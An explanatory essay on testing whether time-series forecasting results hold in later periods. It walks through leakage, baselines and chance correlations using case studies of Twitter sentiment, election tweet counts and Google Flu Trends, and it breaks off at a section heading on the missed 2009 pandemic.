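# Testing whether time-series forecasting results hold in later periods

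## What it means for a forecasting result to hold over time

Temporal validation means checking whether a forecasting method that worked on one period of past data also works on later data. Economists use it to test inflation models, epidemiologists to test disease forecasts, and grid operators to test predictions of solar output. In each field, the future may behave differently from the past data used to build the method, so a good score on old data is only weak evidence that next year's forecasts will be good.

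In a well-known 2010 study, *From Tweets to Polls*, O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared the tone of tweets containing the word "jobs" with surveys of American consumer confidence. The two moved together over 2008 and 2009. The correlation (a measure from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship) was 0.64 with the University of Michigan's index and 0.79 with Gallup's. The result attracted a good deal of interest because tweets are faster and cheaper to collect than surveys. In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues reproduced the Michigan figure almost exactly, at 0.65, with a separately collected set of tweets. They found that the relationship lasted through 2011 but disappeared in the data for 2012 to 2014.

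A forecasting result can stop working in a later period for several different reasons, and we need some vocabulary to tell them apart.

### Signals, outcomes and forecasts

A time series is a sequence of numbers ordered by time, such as weekly new claims for unemployment insurance. Forecasting from a signal uses at least two time series: the signal, which the forecaster can see early, and the outcome, which the forecaster wants to know. A social signal is a time series made from traces of people's behaviour, such as search counts or the tone of posts.

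A forecast estimates a future value. A nowcast estimates a current value that official data will report only later, which is why the textbook Bit by Bit, in *Forecasting and nowcasting*, treats nowcasting as a way of measuring the present. Nowcasting is useful for unemployment claims because the US government publishes each week's count on the Thursday of the following week, more than four days after the week ends (Lee, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025, *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*). All week, though, people tweet about losing their jobs, so *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows* (Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues, 2014) searched roughly a tenth of all tweets for phrases such as "lost my job" and used the counts to estimate the current week's claims.

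The forecast origin is the moment when the forecaster makes the forecast, and the forecast may use only data available by then. This rule is easy to break by accident. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, give the example of a one-day-ahead model whose inputs include averages over all of today. Nobody can run the model before midnight, so an office that works nine to five would get only a same-day forecast from it.

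A score is in-sample if it comes from the data used to build the method, and out-of-sample if it comes from data that played no part in choosing or fitting it. O'Connor and colleagues smoothed the tweets over 30 days and then shifted them in time against the surveys. The shifts that gave the highest correlations in 2008–2009 were 20 days for the Gallup index and 50 days for Michigan's. Because they chose the shifts using the same data, the 0.64 and 0.79 are in-sample figures, even though they fitted nothing as complex as a machine-learning model.

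### Measuring error against a baseline

Correlation is a poor measure of forecast accuracy, because a forecast can rise and fall with the outcome and still be far too high every week. A more direct measure is the mean absolute error, or MAE. With n outcomes y and forecasts ŷ, it is the average size of the misses:

MAE = (1/n) × ( |y₁ − ŷ₁| + |y₂ − ŷ₂| + … + |yₙ − ŷₙ| )

Suppose weekly claims are 300, 320 and 310 thousand over three weeks, and the forecasts were 305, 310 and 310 thousand. The absolute errors are 5, 10 and 0 thousand, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is 15/3 = 5 thousand.

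Whether an MAE of 5 is good depends on the baseline, a simple forecast that a method must beat to be useful. The usual baseline is the last known value. If claims in the preceding week were 290, this baseline forecasts 290, 300 and 320, misses by 10, 20 and 10, and has an MAE of about 13.3, much higher than the method's. If claims barely change the next year, the method's MAE might fall to 4 and the baseline's to 3. The method's error would then be smaller than before, but it would no longer beat the baseline. The comparison with the baseline therefore matters more than the raw error when judging whether a result has lasted.

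Simple baselines can be hard to beat. For a random walk, a series in which each value equals the last one plus unpredictable noise, Hewamalage and colleagues note that the last value is in theory the best possible forecast, and that any method that appears to do better has done so by chance. Antenucci and colleagues found that their Twitter series, on its own, predicted unemployment claims less well than either the previous claims figures or the consensus of professional forecasters. The series was still useful as a supplement, because it explained about 15 percent of the variance in the consensus forecast's errors.

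### Series that change, and the data used to fit them

A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, use a common working definition: the mean and variance are constant, and the covariance between two values depends only on how far apart they are. Hewamalage and colleagues use a stricter one, in which the entire distribution of any run of consecutive values is the same wherever in the series the run begins. Trends, seasons and structural breaks (abrupt, lasting changes) make a series nonstationary. Nonstationary series are common. Cerqueira and colleagues ran a statistical test on 62 real series from various fields, and the test classified 31 as nonstationary.

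Forecasting an outcome from a signal also requires the relationship between them to hold. The tone of tweets and the level of consumer confidence could each keep the same mean and variance for a decade while the relationship between them disappeared. A change in the relationship between inputs and outcome is called concept drift.

How a method copes with change depends partly on its training window, the period of data used to fit it. A fixed window has set start and end dates. An expanding window keeps its start date and grows with each new observation. A rolling window stays the same length, dropping the oldest observation as it adds the newest. Lee and colleagues used a fixed window, training their forecasting model on 208 weeks from 2016 to 2019 and testing it on the 156 weeks from 2020 to 2022. Antenucci and colleagues used an expanding window, refitting their model every week on all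 the data since July 2011, and reported that a one-year rolling window gave quite similar results.

### Why shuffling the data can mislead

Outside forecasting, the standard way to estimate how a model will do on new data is k-fold cross-validation. The analyst splits the observations at random into k groups, often ten, fits the model on all but one group, scores it on the remaining group, and repeats until every group has served as the test. This uses every observation for both fitting and testing, which helps when data are scarce.

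Shuffling a time series changes the task. Suppose the data are daily and a test day is a Wednesday. With ten groups, the chance that both Tuesday and Thursday are in the training data is about four in five. The model then only has to fill a gap, whereas a forecaster on Tuesday night doesn't have Thursday's data. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) makes the same point about a ship's fuel records, where most test points under random splitting have training points on either side. Shuffling also hides change. If a relationship shifted in 2012, a shuffled training set contains plenty of data from after the shift, so the model learns the new pattern before it is tested on it.

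The problem is worse when inputs overlap. Many models take a run of recent values as input, so neighbouring examples share most of their numbers. In the experiments of *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025), leaked information lowered a neural network's measured error under ten-fold cross-validation from 2.09 to 1.68 when the runs were built before the data was split rather than after.

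Cerqueira and colleagues tested how reliable such estimates are. For each of their 62 series, they used eleven procedures to estimate a model's error from the first 70 percent of the data, then compared the estimates with the model's actual error on the last 30 percent. Cross-validation tended to understate the error, while procedures that kept the data in order tended to overstate it. Ordinary shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank of the eleven on the stationary series but was among the worst on the nonstationary ones. *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?* (2018) reports a similar bias in social media data. Across 138 models, every form of cross-validation overstated performance, and random selection did significantly worse than keeping the data in contiguous blocks.

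Shuffling the data before validation does not always distort the error estimate much. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) reports that one solar power model had an error of 11.02 percent under shuffled validation and 11.61 to 11.69 percent under three schemes that preserve time order, a small difference. Hewamalage and colleagues defend ordinary cross-validation for stationary series, provided that the model uses only the series' own past values and leaves no pattern in its errors. They also object that Cerqueira's team used models that did nothing to handle nonstationarity, so the results may partly reflect weak models. That objection seems fair, but an analyst who does not yet know whether a relationship is stable has little basis for assuming the stationarity that shuffling needs. Keeping the data in order is the safer default, although no way of splitting the existing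 data will reveal a structural break that comes after the last available observation.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose an analyst fits the equation y = a + bx to 2008–2009, where x is the tone of "jobs" tweets and y is consumer confidence, and reports a good fit. A reader could take away any of these claims:

- The correlation was real in its window. In 2008–2009 tweets and confidence were connected, and did not just happen to move together.
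- The fitted equation works later. The values of a and b estimated on 2008–2009 still give good forecasts in 2012.
- The method works later if the analyst refits it. The same recipe, with a and b estimated again as data arrive, keeps beating the baseline.

The claim about correlation concerns 2008–2009, so most of the evidence for or against it has to come from those years. An analyst can collect the tweets again, vary choices that shouldn't matter, and check whether tweets unrelated to the economy do just as well. Later data help only indirectly, because a real relationship can end. Conrad and colleagues set out to explain why the relationship had faded, but after checks of this kind they concluded that they had no evidence it had ever been more than chance.

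To test the fitted equation, the analyst holds a and b fixed, feeds in new values of x, and scores the forecasts. Hewamalage and colleagues follow older usage in calling this "updating" and reserve "recalibration" for re-estimating the parameters. Equations with fixed parameters sometimes keep forecasting well. In Lee and colleagues' test, the model trained on data up to 2019 improved on predictions from past claims and the professional consensus through the pandemic years. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution, a classical seasonal model that received new observations but kept its original parameters beat a more flexible machine-learning model at every forecast horizon.

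Testing the method means repeating the whole fitting procedure at one forecast origin after another, using only the data available at each origin. The keyword, the way of scoring tone, the smoothing, the type of window and the schedule for refitting all stay fixed. If the analyst adjusts any of these after seeing the later results, the test is no longer out-of-sample. The statistician Rob Hyndman raised the same distinction in a 2023 blog post, asking whether people who run such tests are choosing a specific model or a class of models.

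One of these claims can hold while another fails. If b drifts slowly from 2 down to 1, the frozen equation gets steadily worse while a refitted one follows the change. If b never moves, refitting on a short window only adds noise, and the frozen equation may well forecast better. If b changes sign every few months, the correlation in each window can be real even though every refit comes too late to be useful. *Drift Happens* (2026) shows the difference with a grid that has a row for each date at which training stopped and a column for each evaluation period. Each row shows how one frozen model's accuracy changes over time, and the cells just past each training cutoff show how a regularly retrained model would have done.

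The Michigan unemployment index followed official claims closely from July 2012 to November 2013, under a procedure by Antenucci and colleagues that re-estimated the coefficients every week. Conrad and colleagues report that the two began to diverge in mid-2014 and had not returned to their earlier agreement. If the project's website kept to the published procedure, weekly re-estimation did not prevent the divergence.

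### Two meanings of "continuously updated"

Most tests of this kind rely on data that someone keeps updating. An update can add new observations, such as the latest week's value, and it can also change old ones, because statistical agencies revise figures they have already published.

A new observation provides another out-of-sample test, whereas a revision changes the value against which an earlier forecast was scored. Antenucci and colleagues found that their index explained about 15 percent of the variance in the consensus forecast's errors when they measured those errors against the preliminary claims figures, and 19 percent when they used the figures as revised a week later. They suggest that traders may care more about the preliminary number, which moves markets, and policymakers about the revised one.

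Official figures can also mislead by changing when the underlying economy has not. In September 2013, reported claims in California fell by 25,412 in one week, which the Labor Department attributed to the Labor Day holiday and computer system updates. The Twitter index showed no such fall. It therefore missed the published number, but it was probably a more accurate measure of how many people were losing their jobs.

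Data revisions can make a reconstructed forecast look better than any real forecast from that time could have. If an analyst simulates a 2013 forecast using today's file, the model receives corrected figures that nobody had in 2013. A valid reconstruction needs the data vintage for each forecast origin, meaning the dataset exactly as it stood on that date.

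## Results that were chance from the start

A forecasting result can fail in later data even if nothing in the world has changed. If the signal and the outcome were never related, the good score in the first window was luck, and there is no reason to expect it to continue. Such luck is more likely than it sounds, even with hundreds of days of data, because a slowly moving series contains far fewer independent observations than days, and because an analyst who tries many versions of a signal will often find one that happens to fit. The comparison of "jobs" tweets with consumer confidence shows both effects well, because O'Connor and colleagues described their choices openly and Conrad and colleagues later varied them one at a time.

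### The choices behind the 2010 correlations

O'Connor's team drew their "jobs" tweets from a collection of about a billion. They counted a tweet as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of about 1,600 positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of about 1,200 negative words, so a single tweet could be both. The score for a day was the ratio of the two counts:

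x = positive tweets / negative tweets

This ratio fluctuated from day to day, so they averaged it over consecutive days before shifting it in time relative to the surveys.

They tried several alternatives at most of these steps. Averaging over 7, 15 and 30 days gave peak correlations with Gallup's index of 0.72, 0.76 and 0.79. A 60-day average often did better than a 30-day one against the University of Michigan's index. They compared shifts of up to about three months in both directions. They also tried other keywords. With 15-day averaging and no shift, "jobs" correlated with Gallup's index at 0.73, "job" at 0.10 and "economy" at 0.07.

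O'Connor and colleagues took the keyword result as a warning about text processing, since many programs merge "job" with "jobs", which would have spoiled the correlation. The result is also a reason to doubt the correlation. If tweets reflect how people feel about the economy, it is hard to see why that feeling should appear in tweets containing "jobs" but be almost absent from those containing "job" or "economy".

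The same paper contains a forecasting test that attracted less attention than the correlations. The team refitted their equation each day on past data only and forecast Gallup's index a month ahead. Forecasts from tweets correlated with the actual index at 0.775, forecasts from the index's own earlier value at 0.804, and forecasts from both at 0.810. So even in the original window, adding tweets barely improved on a forecast from the index alone. The fitted weight on tweets was near zero or negative through 2008 and early 2009, and tweets became a useful predictor only from the middle of 2009.

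### How much evidence two years contain

If each of the 731 days in 2008 and 2009 were an independent observation, the correlation between two unrelated series would have a standard error (how far it typically falls from zero by chance) of about 1/√731, or 0.04. A correlation of 0.65 would then be about 17 standard errors from zero, much too far to plausibly be due to chance.

But the days are not independent after smoothing. Two 30-day averages taken one day apart share 29 of their 30 days, and they share none only if they are taken at least 30 days apart. Two years therefore contain about 731/30 ≈ 24 separate blocks, a count called the effective sample size. The standard error is then about 1/√24, or 0.20, which is about five times what it would be if all 731 days were independent.

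The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.20, an analyst who tries 100 unrelated versions of the signal and reports the best should expect a correlation of about 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.5 by chance alone.

That is high for unrelated series, though still below the published 0.64 and 0.79. The calculation makes two main simplifications, one that raises the figure and one that lowers it.

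The first is that it treats the 24 blocks as independent, which would be right only if smoothing were the sole source of persistence. Consumer confidence persists by itself. It slid through most of 2008 and recovered in early 2009, so much of the correlation depends on a single fall and a single rise. A standard approximation for series whose memory fades at a steady rate is

effective size = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

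where a and b are the correlations between successive values of each series. If both are 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, 24 blocks are worth 24 × 0.51/1.49, or about 8.

The second simplification is to treat the 100 versions as independent. Shifting a 30-day average by one day barely changes it, so a search over 180 days of shifts contains only about six distinct tries. With three keywords and a few smoothing lengths, O'Connor's search may amount to about 20 independent tries.

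The expected best correlation between unrelated series depends on both numbers:

| Effective blocks | Standard error | Best of 20 tries | Best of 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 731 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

These values are rough and are adjusted because a correlation cannot exceed 1. With eight blocks and 20 tries, chance alone gives a correlation of about 0.7, close to what O'Connor and colleagues reported. The size of their correlation is therefore weak evidence against chance, though this doesn't prove that their result was chance, since nobody knows the right number of blocks or tries. Over two years, two smooth and unrelated series will usually line up fairly well at some shift. O'Connor and colleagues argued that if tweets and polls moved at random relative to each other, the correlation would stay close to zero at every shift, so the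 peaks they saw pointed to real information. That argument would work for a very long series, but not for one this short.

Searches can also be much larger than this one. Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from web searches, using terms that Google's engineers chose from 50 million candidates.

An analyst can measure the effect directly instead of guessing the number of blocks and tries. They collect several hundred signals that cannot plausibly relate to the outcome, such as the tone of tweets containing randomly chosen words, and run the whole search over smoothing lengths and shifts on each one. The best correlation for each signal shows what the search yields by chance. If a tenth of the random words reach a correlation of 0.65, the same correlation for "jobs" is weak evidence of a real relationship.

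### What happened when the choices changed

Conrad and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. They drew 500 "jobs" tweets per day from a commercial archive and sorted them by program into five groups. On average 8 percent concerned news or politics, 28 percent the writer's own job, and 27 percent were job advertisements. Another 12 percent were irrelevant, being mostly about Steve Jobs, the television show *Dirty Jobs* or sex, and the rest were miscellaneous. The program agreed with a human reader on about three quarters of a test sample. They then scored each group in three ways that all seem reasonable, keeping the 30-day smoothing and the 50-day shift. The correlations with the Michigan index for 2008–2009 were:

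| Tweets | positive / negative | (positive − negative) / total | positive / (positive + negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "jobs" tweets | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| News and politics | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Personal | −0.23 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Advertisements | 0.71 | −0.24 | 0.32 |
| Irrelevant | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The top row is the most damaging, because O'Connor and colleagues would have found no relationship at all with the second formula. The first and third formulas always put the days in the same order, since a day with a higher ratio of positive to negative tweets also has a higher positive share, but they differ in how far apart they place unusual days. O'Connor's daily ratio spiked as high as 10. Under the first formula, such a day scores five times as high as a day with a ratio of 2, whereas under the third the two days score 0.91 and 0.67. The fall from 0.65 to 0.48 therefore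 suggests that a few extreme days contributed a good part of the original correlation.

If the tone of tweets tracked economic opinion, news and politics should have had the highest correlation and irrelevant tweets the lowest. Instead, the correlation was 0.71 for advertisements, 0.42 for irrelevant tweets, and only 0.17 for news and politics. Conrad and colleagues considered whether job ads might become more cheerful and more frequent when the economy improves and people feel confident. They rejected this explanation because the correlation for advertisements ranges from 0.71 to −0.24 depending on the formula. In slight defence of the original result, news and politics made up only about 40 of the 500 tweets per day, and a small sample gives a noisy signal, which lowers any true correlation. But the irrelevant group was not much larger, at about 60 per day, and it had a higher correlation.

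The choice of word list mattered less, with three different lists giving correlations between 0.56 and 0.66 for all tweets together. Two programs that score the tone of each tweet by more elaborate rules gave 0.54 and 0.18, and their daily scores correlated with each other at only 0.54. Conrad and colleagues also calculated the correlation for every smoothing length from 1 to 100 days and every shift up to 100 days either way. It was highest with the longest smoothing and with tweets running 100 days ahead of the survey. A lead of more than three months is hard to explain, though people on Twitter might plausibly form opinions a few days before everyone else. A correlation that keeps growing toward the edge of the search looks more like the result of shifting two long swings until they line up.

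To reduce the influence of long swings, they also used a measure called comovement, which ignores the size of changes and counts how often the two series move in the same direction:

comovement = (periods in which both rise or both fall) / (T − 1)

Unrelated series should score about 0.5. The scores for all "jobs" tweets were 0.47 from day to day and 0.52 from week to week. The month-to-month score was higher, at 0.70, but two years contain only 23 monthly changes. If each were a coin toss, a score of 0.70 or more would come up about one time in twenty, and the monthly results covered six sets of tweets with three different starting days. Starting months on the 2nd instead of the 1st lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.61 and raised the score for irrelevant tweets from 0.57 to 0.70.

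Comovement is an imperfect substitute for correlation. Daily changes in both the survey and the tweets are mostly noise, so a real relationship that operates over several months could easily score near 0.5. The daily and weekly figures are evidence against a close relationship between short-term movements, but much weaker evidence against a slow one.

### Was there ever a relationship?

Conrad and colleagues then kept O'Connor's settings and calculated the correlation for each year separately:

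| 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

The yearly figures jump up and down rather than fading gradually, and even the figure for 2008, which made up half of the original window, is only 0.21. Conrad and colleagues concluded that there had never been a relationship.

The arithmetic that cast doubt on the original result can also test that conclusion. One year smoothed over 30 days holds about 12 blocks, so the standard error of a yearly correlation is about 0.29. If the true correlation were zero, yearly values between roughly −0.6 and 0.6 would be unsurprising. Only 2009 lies outside that range, and O'Connor and colleagues had picked the settings using a window that includes 2009. But the same margin applies around other true values, so the 0.02 for 2012 is compatible with no relationship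 and also with a fairly strong one.

The jumps between years are not good evidence either. The seven values have a standard deviation of about 0.26, which is roughly the scatter that 12 blocks per year would produce around a constant correlation of 0.3. With that much noise, we could not detect a slow decline from, say, 0.4 to 0.1. If we leave out 2008 and 2009, because the settings were chosen on them, the remaining five values average 0.24 with a standard error of about 0.15, a little over one and a half standard errors above zero. That isn't enough to establish a relationship, but it is also poor evidence that none exists.

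Another set of figures from the same paper supports the same conclusion. One question in the Michigan survey is whether the country will have good or bad times financially over the next year. Conrad and colleagues compared the answers with the tone of all "jobs" tweets, using a different word list. All seven yearly correlations were positive, from 0.07 in 2013 to 0.84 in 2009, which would be unusual for unrelated series. However, some of the same researchers had earlier picked out this question because it fitted well in 2008–2011, so only the last three values (0.18, 0.07 and 0.70) are a test on new data. Tweets about news and politics, which should be the closest match for a question about the national economy, correlated no more strongly with the answers than the other groups of tweets did.

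Conrad and colleagues say in their abstract that they found no evidence of anything more than chance, and that statement is well supported. But 12 blocks per year are too few to support the stronger claim that there never was a relationship. The difference matters more to a social scientist than to a forecaster, because a true correlation of 0.3 would account for 9 percent of the variation in consumer confidence, and the previous poll alone accounts for far more. Conrad and colleagues have published the daily survey averages and the daily tone scores, so anyone can look for a weak relationship.

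*The Stability of Economic Correlations over Time* (Pasek, Yan and colleagues, 2018) interprets much the same pattern differently. Pasek and Conrad worked on both papers. The 2018 paper also reports that the match between tweets and surveys varied a great deal over time, but it links this variation to the economy, as the two seemed to agree when economic conditions were volatile. Agreement was closest when the survey asked about recent changes in the national economy rather than people's own finances. Agreement did not depend on how closely Twitter users resembled the general population, which counts against the common explanation that such signals fail because Twitter users are unrepresentative.

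A relationship that appears only in turbulent periods is plausible. When confidence barely moves, most of the movement in a survey is sampling noise, which another series can match only by chance. When confidence drops sharply, there is a real change to detect, and people are probably talking about it more. But turbulence also makes chance correlations larger, because two series that each make one big swing will often line up. The yearly figures fit the idea only partly. Confidence slid through most of 2008, yet the correlation that year was 0.21, compared with 0.66 in the recovery year. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to define volatility in advance, state how much of it the relationship requires, and then test new turbulent periods. An explanation chosen after seeing the good and bad years is one more analytic choice on top of the many already made.

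### Twitter mood and the Dow Jones index

The best-known claim about tweets and the stock market rested on a much shorter test. Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010), in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, collected almost 10 million tweets from February to December 2008. They used the tweets in which people described their own state, with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me", to build seven daily mood series. One compared positive and negative words, and the other six measured moods they labelled calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy.

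The first test was whether past mood helped to explain daily changes in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, after accounting for past changes in the index. Economists call this a Granger causality test, although it tests for prediction, not causation. Seven mood series and seven lag lengths gave 49 p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if mood were irrelevant. Four of the 49 were below 0.05, when two or three would be expected by chance. All four came from the calm series at neighbouring lags, which share most of their data, so they amount to about one finding.

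Bollen and colleagues then trained a neural network to forecast the index and tested it on the 15 trading days from December 1 to December 19, 2008. With only the past three days of the index as input, the network predicted the direction correctly on 11 days, or 73.3 percent. Adding calm improved this by only two days, to 13, or 86.7 percent (the abstract prints 87.6).

To check for luck, Bollen and colleagues calculated that a coin would get exactly 13 of 15 days right with a probability of 0.32 percent, or 3.4 percent after allowing for about 11 test windows of that length in their data. But the relevant comparison is with the network without mood data, which had already got 11 days right. If its true success rate was 11 in 15, it would score 13 or more about one time in five with no help from tweets. Bollen and colleagues also compared seven sets of mood inputs, which got between 7 and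 13 of the 15 days right, and the 86.7 percent was the best of these results. They had chosen those three weeks in December because the market had calmed down and there were no unusual events. That was a sensible way to get a clean test, but it doesn't show how the method would do in ordinary, less calm months.

Bollen and colleagues started their data on February 28, 2008, without saying why. In *Shy of the Character Limit*, Lachanski and Pav (2017) bought the matching tweets from Twitter, built their own version of the calm series, and tested it both from that date and from July 19, 2007. In the original window, the p-values for one to five lags ran from 0.029 to 0.084, something like the published effect. With the earlier start, they ran from 0.126 to 0.294.

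They also forecast 40 trading days in November and December 2008 that they had not used for fitting. A linear model got the direction right 60.0 percent of the time without mood and 62.5 percent with it, a difference of one day in 40. A more flexible model did worse with mood, getting 57.5 percent right compared with 67.5 percent without it.

The re-test has limits. Lachanski and Pav did not have the original scoring program, so they selected a calm series that looked like the published graph, and a similar-looking series can still differ in ways that matter. Some tweets had also disappeared since 2008. Twitter was small in 2007, so the signal in the added months is noisier, which would weaken even a real effect. Still, the original claim was implausibly large. Lachanski and Pav cite a simulation by Pav in which a trader with 86.7 percent accuracy earns a Sharpe ratio (the return above a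 safe investment, divided by its variability) of more than 8, well outside the range of published strategies for timing the market. A hedge fund that had hired two of the original researchers as consultants showed no sign of such returns and closed within a year, though funds close for many reasons.

A later study shows a better way to claim that a relationship exists only some of the time. In *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns*, Ranco, Aleksovski and colleagues (2015) followed 1.5 million tweets about the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index over 15 months. Over the whole period, the correlations between tone and returns were low, and only a few companies passed the Granger test. But around days with a burst of tweets about a company, the tone of the tweets matched whether its share price rose or fell relative to the market. These moves were about 1 to 2 percent over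 several days. The researchers picked those days by the number of tweets, not by how well the relationship held. They cite an earlier study that reached similar conclusions with other companies, a different scoring program and data from 2010, three years before theirs began. An effect that appears in two separate periods is much less likely to be due to chance in one of them, although a match around busy days is not yet a usable forecast.

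### Counting tweets before a German election

In *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues counted mentions of six parties in about 100,000 tweets posted between August 13 and September 19, 2009, before the German federal election of September 27. They compared each party's share of mentions with its share of the vote. The two shares differed by about 1.65 percentage points on average, close to the error of conventional polls. The researchers concluded that the number of tweets alone reflected the election result.

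Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with a separate collection of tweets. Using the same dates and parties as Tumasjan's team, they got an even smaller average error, 1.51 points. Extending the count by eight days, to election day, raised the error to 2.13 points. Moving the start date later also raised it gradually, to 3.34 points when they counted only the last three days of the original period. Nothing in the campaign made August 13 a natural start date or September 19 a natural end date, and Tumasjan's team gave no reason for choosing them.

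The change of dates does not by itself refute the result, since an average miss of about 2 points is still respectable and a three-day count is bound to be noisy. But tweets from the final week made the forecast worse, which is a problem because opinions measured closer to the vote should normally predict it better.

The choice of parties had a far larger effect. Tumasjan and colleagues had counted only the six parties that entered parliament. Jungherr and colleagues added the Pirate Party, a new group with a strong online following. It received 34.8 percent of the mentions, more than any other party, but 2.1 percent of the votes cast for the seven parties. The average error rose to more than 9 percentage points.

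Jungherr and colleagues anticipated the defence that leaving out the Pirates was reasonable because everybody knew they would not get into parliament. People knew this largely from opinion polls, they argued, and a method that needs polls to decide which parties to count is not an independent alternative to polls. Tumasjan's team replied in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2012) that the evidence supported their original conclusions.

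Unlike the "jobs" tweets, party mentions surely have some connection to votes, because large parties attract more discussion than small ones, and a count of mentions will pick that up in most elections. But the precision may have been chance. Six vote shares from one election are very few data points, and the dates and parties were open to choice, so an average miss of 1.65 points is weak evidence of the error to expect next time. Measuring that error would require fixing the parties and dates before the next election and then counting the mentions.

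## Relationships that change, and the case of Google Flu Trends

People who feel ill look up their symptoms, so a link between flu searches and flu is more plausible than one between "jobs" tweets and consumer confidence. Google Flu Trends, which published search-based flu estimates from 2008 to 2015, still missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic and later put flu at more than twice its official level. A relationship can be real when an analyst measures it and change afterwards. How much damage the change does and how soon anyone can notice it depend on what has changed.

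### Four ways the data can change

Call the signal x and the outcome y. The joint distribution at time t, which gives the probability of each pair of values, splits into two factors:

p_t(x, y) = p_t(x) × p_t(y | x)

The factor p_t(x) describes how often each value of the signal occurs. p_t(y | x) describes how likely each outcome is for a given value of the signal, and a forecasting equation is an attempt to estimate it.

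Sometimes only the inputs change. Suppose x is the number of flu searches per thousand searches, y is the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu, and the true relationship is y = x². In the training window, x stays between 1 and 2, where the straight line y = 3x − 2 is off by at most 0.25 percentage points. Then a severe winter pushes x up to 4. The line gives 10 percent, but the true figure is 16 percent, even though the relationship between searches and visits has not changed. If the analyst had fitted a quadratic curve instead, the estimate would have stayed accurate.

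In concept drift, p_t(y | x) changes. Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x, but over several years people become twice as likely to search when they are ill, so it gradually becomes y = x. When x is 3, the old equation then gives 6 percent, while the true figure is 3. The inputs can look normal while this happens. The errors all have the same sign, and they are largest at the peak of the season because they grow with x.

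A structural break is just as lasting but happens all at once. If a health agency adds a new group of clinics and every reported figure rises by 1.5 points, y = 2x becomes y = 2x + 1.5 within a week, and forecasts from a frozen equation are 1.5 points too low from then on. Refitting on a rolling window corrects the error slowly. Ten weeks after the break, a 50-week window contains only 10 weeks of new data, so the refitted constant has risen by 10/50 × 1.5 = 0.3 and the forecasts are still 1.2 points too low.

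A series can also wander without any change in the rule that produces it. The random walk, written here with shocks e_t, is the simplest case:

y_t = y_{t−1} + e_t

Such a series has a unit root, meaning that the coefficient on the previous value is exactly one. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the typical change over h weeks is 0.5 × √h, which is 1 point after four weeks and 3.6 points after a year. With a coefficient of 0.5, each shock fades by half every week, and the typical error of long forecasts levels off at about 0.6 points. A historical average is therefore a poor forecast of a wandering series and gets worse with time. The usual remedy is to model the changes from week to week, which are stationary even though the level is not. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, used a flu model of this type, with a statistical test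 to decide whether it needed to work with changes. Two wandering series can also move together for years and then diverge, which looks like concept drift even if the series were never related.

A forecaster can see immediately that the input x has reached 4 when it had never passed 2. But they can detect a change in p_t(y | x) only after the outcomes arrive, which takes one or two weeks for American flu data.

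### How Google built the system

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from clinics on the percentage of visits that are for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, tried to estimate that percentage before the CDC published it. They started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches in the United States and divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week. For every search term separately, they then fitted the equation

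logit(I) = α × logit(Q) + error

where I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the term's share of searches, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The Google Flu Trends team had 128 weeks of official data for each of nine regions. For each search term and region, they ran a four-fold cross-validation, holding out 32 weeks at a time, which gave 36 correlations per term. They ranked the terms by average correlation, then combined the top-ranked terms, adding more to see how the fit changed. The top 45 terms gave the best fit to the held-out data. Accuracy dropped steeply when they added the 81st term, "oscar nominations". They then fitted a single coefficient to all 128 × 9 = 1,152 data points, using the combined share of the 45 terms as Q.

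Choosing among 50 million candidates with 1,152 data points risks the kind of chance match that probably made the "jobs" tweets look more predictive than they were. Ginsberg and colleagues had a partial defence, because a term that matches flu by coincidence in one region is unlikely to do so in the other eight. But winter comes to all nine regions at about the same time, and the 128 weeks covered only four flu seasons, so any search that rises every winter would have fitted them fairly well. Of the 55 terms ranked just below the chosen 45, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and their topics included high school basketball. The CDC had also published no figures outside the flu season, so the team fitted the equation without any summer weeks.

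The system then did well on new data: over 42 later weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, compared with 0.90 in the data used for fitting. During the 2007–08 season, the team also sent the CDC weekly estimates from preliminary versions before the official figures existed. This was a more demanding test than most work on social signals had faced. But it covered little more than one flu season, so it showed little more than that the equation worked for another ordinary winter. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that a pandemic might cause healthy people to search out of worry and make the estimates too high.

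### The missed pandemic

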